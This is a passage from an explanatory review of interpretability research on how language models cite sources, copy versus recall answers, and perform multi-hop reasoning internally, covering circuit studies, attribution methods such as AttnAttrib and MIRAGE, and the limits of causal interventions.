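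One of these conditions involves matching names. The question about Uganda is the same in both runs, but copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. That state must carry information about the document, apparently that it contains the same name. The researchers call this a shallow heuristic, but their irrelevant documents lacked both the name and the answer, and a model that carefully checked whether a document gives Uganda's capital would also have to match the name. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would better test how shallow the check is.

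The researchers also expected that if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there, its state at the answer word would be central to the citation. Even if the model outputs "Kampala" in both runs, a state that recorded the word's source would differ between them. But the state at the answer word was not among the main drivers of the citation. The researchers suggest that citing may depend on a process that runs alongside answering.

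This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The researchers also report a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, so the state at those tokens plays some part. They didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't tell how much the two processes share. The result is compatible with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that models report their sources from the state left over from answering, because that state covered the question as well as the answer.

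Changing the strength of the components gives further evidence that citing and answering are partly separate. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citation by 1.2 made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed and hardly changed its answers. Weakening the components that citation depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Across the full dataset, though, strengthening the components also produced slightly more citations of irrelevant documents, so they seem to control how readily the model cites as well as how accurately.

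On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, the same adjustment raised the share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others only from 0.1% to 2.4%. This score may be too low, because it didn't count citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1". The required documents are the gold ones, so the test measures agreement with human labels, not faithfulness.

### Separate components for copying and recall

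In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for two circuits, or sets of connected components, that produce the answer itself. One would copy the answer from the text, and the other would recall it from training.

They built 1,000 questions for each circuit. For copying, they replaced the answer in the text with a similar but false one, for example by placing the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. A model that answers "New York" must have taken it from the text. For recall, they replaced the answer with a dash, so a model that answers "Seattle" must have learned it in training.

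The researchers then inserted states from a run with an unrelated text and question into the original run. After each insertion, they restored every other component to its original state to measure only the changed component's direct effect on the output. In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, about 10 attention heads were enough to account for nearly all of the copying, while recall involved more than 30. MLPs also mattered more for recall, and the two circuits had few components in common.

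Basu and colleagues checked the circuits with further interventions. Disabling the copying circuit lowered accuracy on HotpotQA and two other datasets more than disabling a random circuit did. For questions with a dash in the text, they also tried to make the model copy the dash. It did so for 92% of these questions when they strengthened the copying circuit's attention to the dash, and for 68% when they disabled the main recall MLPs.

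These results suggest a way to study an answer that is available from both sources. Researchers can break down a transformer's final scores into contributions from its components, which lets them estimate how much each circuit added without removing anything. Suppose the copying heads add 5 points to the score for "pygmy", the recall components add 4, and the best alternative scores 3. If either circuit were disabled, "pygmy" would still have the highest score, so a deletion test wouldn't show that both contributed.

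The breakdown would miss indirect effects, where one component changes what a later one does. Basu and colleagues also built their circuits from texts that contradicted the model's memory or left the answer blank. Another test would be needed to show that the same components do the same jobs when text and memory agree.

### Attribution methods that use internal signals

Basu and colleagues noticed that a few heads in the copying circuit focus sharply on where the answer appears in the text. Their attribution method, AttnAttrib, uses one of these heads. As the model writes each word of its answer, AttnAttrib records which part of the text gets the most attention from that head. It then returns the parts with the highest attention values, without any extra runs of the model.

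For short answers, AttnAttrib matched labelled sources better than methods such as asking the model for its source or using gradients. Some of these tests used altered answers that the model was unlikely to know, which makes the labels more informative. For long answers, the test was to remove the highlighted text and measure the change in the response's probability.

The method performs worse on questions with more hops. For Vicuna, one of the three models, F1 fell from 0.57 on questions classed as one-hop to 0.36 on those classed as five-hop. A head that tracks the answer's location would miss a bridge paragraph such as the one on the Lomako reserve. Basu and colleagues recommend building a circuit from multi-hop questions to address this.

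A more serious problem is that the head still attends to the answer's place in the text when the model answers from memory, so AttnAttrib would point to a source that the model didn't take its answer from. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that attention patterns alone are weak evidence of what caused an output, and that intervening on the heads gives stronger evidence. AttnAttrib uses interventions to choose its head, but attributes each answer using attention alone.

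MIRAGE, a method from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first tests whether each word of the answer was sensitive to the documents:

sensitivity = KL( P(word | documents) ‖ P(word | no documents) )

KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions differ with and without the documents. For each word with a high divergence, the method finds the word the model would have predicted without the documents. It then uses gradients to find the parts of the documents that raised the probability of the actual word relative to the alternative.

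If a model would generate "pygmy" with or without the bonobo paragraph, the sensitivity is low and MIRAGE may attach no citation, even if the model copied the word from that paragraph.

Qi and colleagues checked MIRAGE mainly against judgments of whether a passage supports an answer. On short answers in five languages, its best uncalibrated version agreed with human labels 83.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an entailment model that used machine translation. On longer answers, they graded citations with an entailment model. They say they are not trying to claim optimal faithfulness, but they present individual examples as evidence of faithfulness.

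In one example, a model wrote that entering a code can prevent false alarms and cited a document that describes using a code to stop a siren. The document doesn't support the claim, and MIRAGE cited nothing for it. Qi and colleagues count this as a success, but the model could have misread the document, in which case the document did influence the false claim.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of methods like these in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave five models texts that contradict what the models had learned, so each answer shows which source the model used. One text places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara, and another places it in Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", a correct attribution should highlight the second text.

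A method built from the attention heads that matter most for using context did best overall. Integrated gradients and ordinary attention weights did poorly in most conditions. These results don't refute MIRAGE, which uses a different kind of gradient, but they show that access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee accuracy. Every method became less accurate as the text grew longer. With two texts, the two attention-based methods tended to be biased towards the earlier one, and the other two methods towards the later one.

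### Does the model identify the bridge?

Looking inside a model can also show whether it goes through an intermediate answer or straight from the question to the final one. Most of this research uses questions without documents, so it concerns facts that the model recalls. It is still relevant to multi-hop datasets, because when one gold passage is removed, a model may fill in the missing fact from memory.

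*Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes a common pattern in which early layers identify the bridge and later layers use it to find the answer. Some failures occur because the model identifies the bridge too late, leaving few layers for the second step. Researchers tested this explanation by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers to work with. This corrected some of the errors.

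In an early study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the model internally recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall helped it use what it knew about his mother. They found much stronger evidence for the first step than for the second, and larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

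A right answer to such a question doesn't prove that the model took both steps, because it may have learned a direct association between the question's subject and the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude this. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also excluded cases where a model could guess the answer from part of the question. This left 7,232 questions, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born.

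They then counted how often models answered correctly, without writing out any steps, when they knew both of the separate facts.

| Model (2024) | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall figures are weak evidence about other types. The high figures for countries come from at most 166 questions. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall score rose to 92.8%. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models may do better without writing out steps, although the questions in that study offered four options and didn't rule out learned associations.

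Yang and colleagues also looked for the bridge inside Mistral 7B. They copied the state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a different prompt and checked whether the model produced the year. Bridges appeared more often for countries than for years, and the models also succeeded more often with countries. Pan and colleagues cite this work as showing that models bypass the bridge entirely on questions with shortcuts. That overstates the result, because the experiment compared types of bridge, not questions with and without shortcuts.

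Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that a model can reason through an intermediate fact and take a shortcut at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They built a simplified copy of the model from about 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affected each other. They found one path that led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. They also found a direct shortcut to the answer.

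They then tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate state therefore affected the answer, even though the model also had a shortcut. So there may be no single answer to whether the model followed the chain or took the shortcut.

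There is less evidence about bridges in documents, but *HeadMem* (2026) identifies a possible obstacle. The attention heads it examined find relevant text in long contexts by looking up words from the question, so they miss evidence that shares no words with it. Disabling 16 of these heads lowered a Llama model's score on a retrieval test from 82.5 to 54.4. On the bonobo question, a model relying on such heads would find the reserve easily but need another way to reach the second paragraph, such as looking up "bonobo" or searching for an animal.

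### How far the internal evidence goes

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, calls causal interventions the gold standard for locating what produces a behaviour, but notes that they need a lot of computation. They also share some problems with deleting text. Disabling a component can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. If two heads do the same job, disabling either one may have no effect, just as deleting one of two duplicate passages may not change the answer.

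Scale is another limitation. Van Dort and Heuss studied one small model with one-sentence documents. Basu and colleagues found similar copying heads in a 70-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the approach can work on larger models. But outsiders can't examine a commercial model if its developer keeps the internals private. Even at Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's summary of that work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of tens of words, whereas a HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs.

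The method used in the Dallas example also doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which matters for documents. It explains only what happens to the information those patterns carry. For example, it could show that the word "bonobo" affected the answer, but not why the model attended to the bonobo paragraph instead of one of the distractors.

For these reasons, researchers usually treat an internal explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the model. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the final output the most important check, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the internal effects they measure. To run such a test on the bonobo question, researchers could put a made-up name in the paragraph and disable the heads they think copy it. A model that has learned the real name should then return to "pygmy chimpanzee". If it still gives the made-up name,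 it must have another way of copying from the text.
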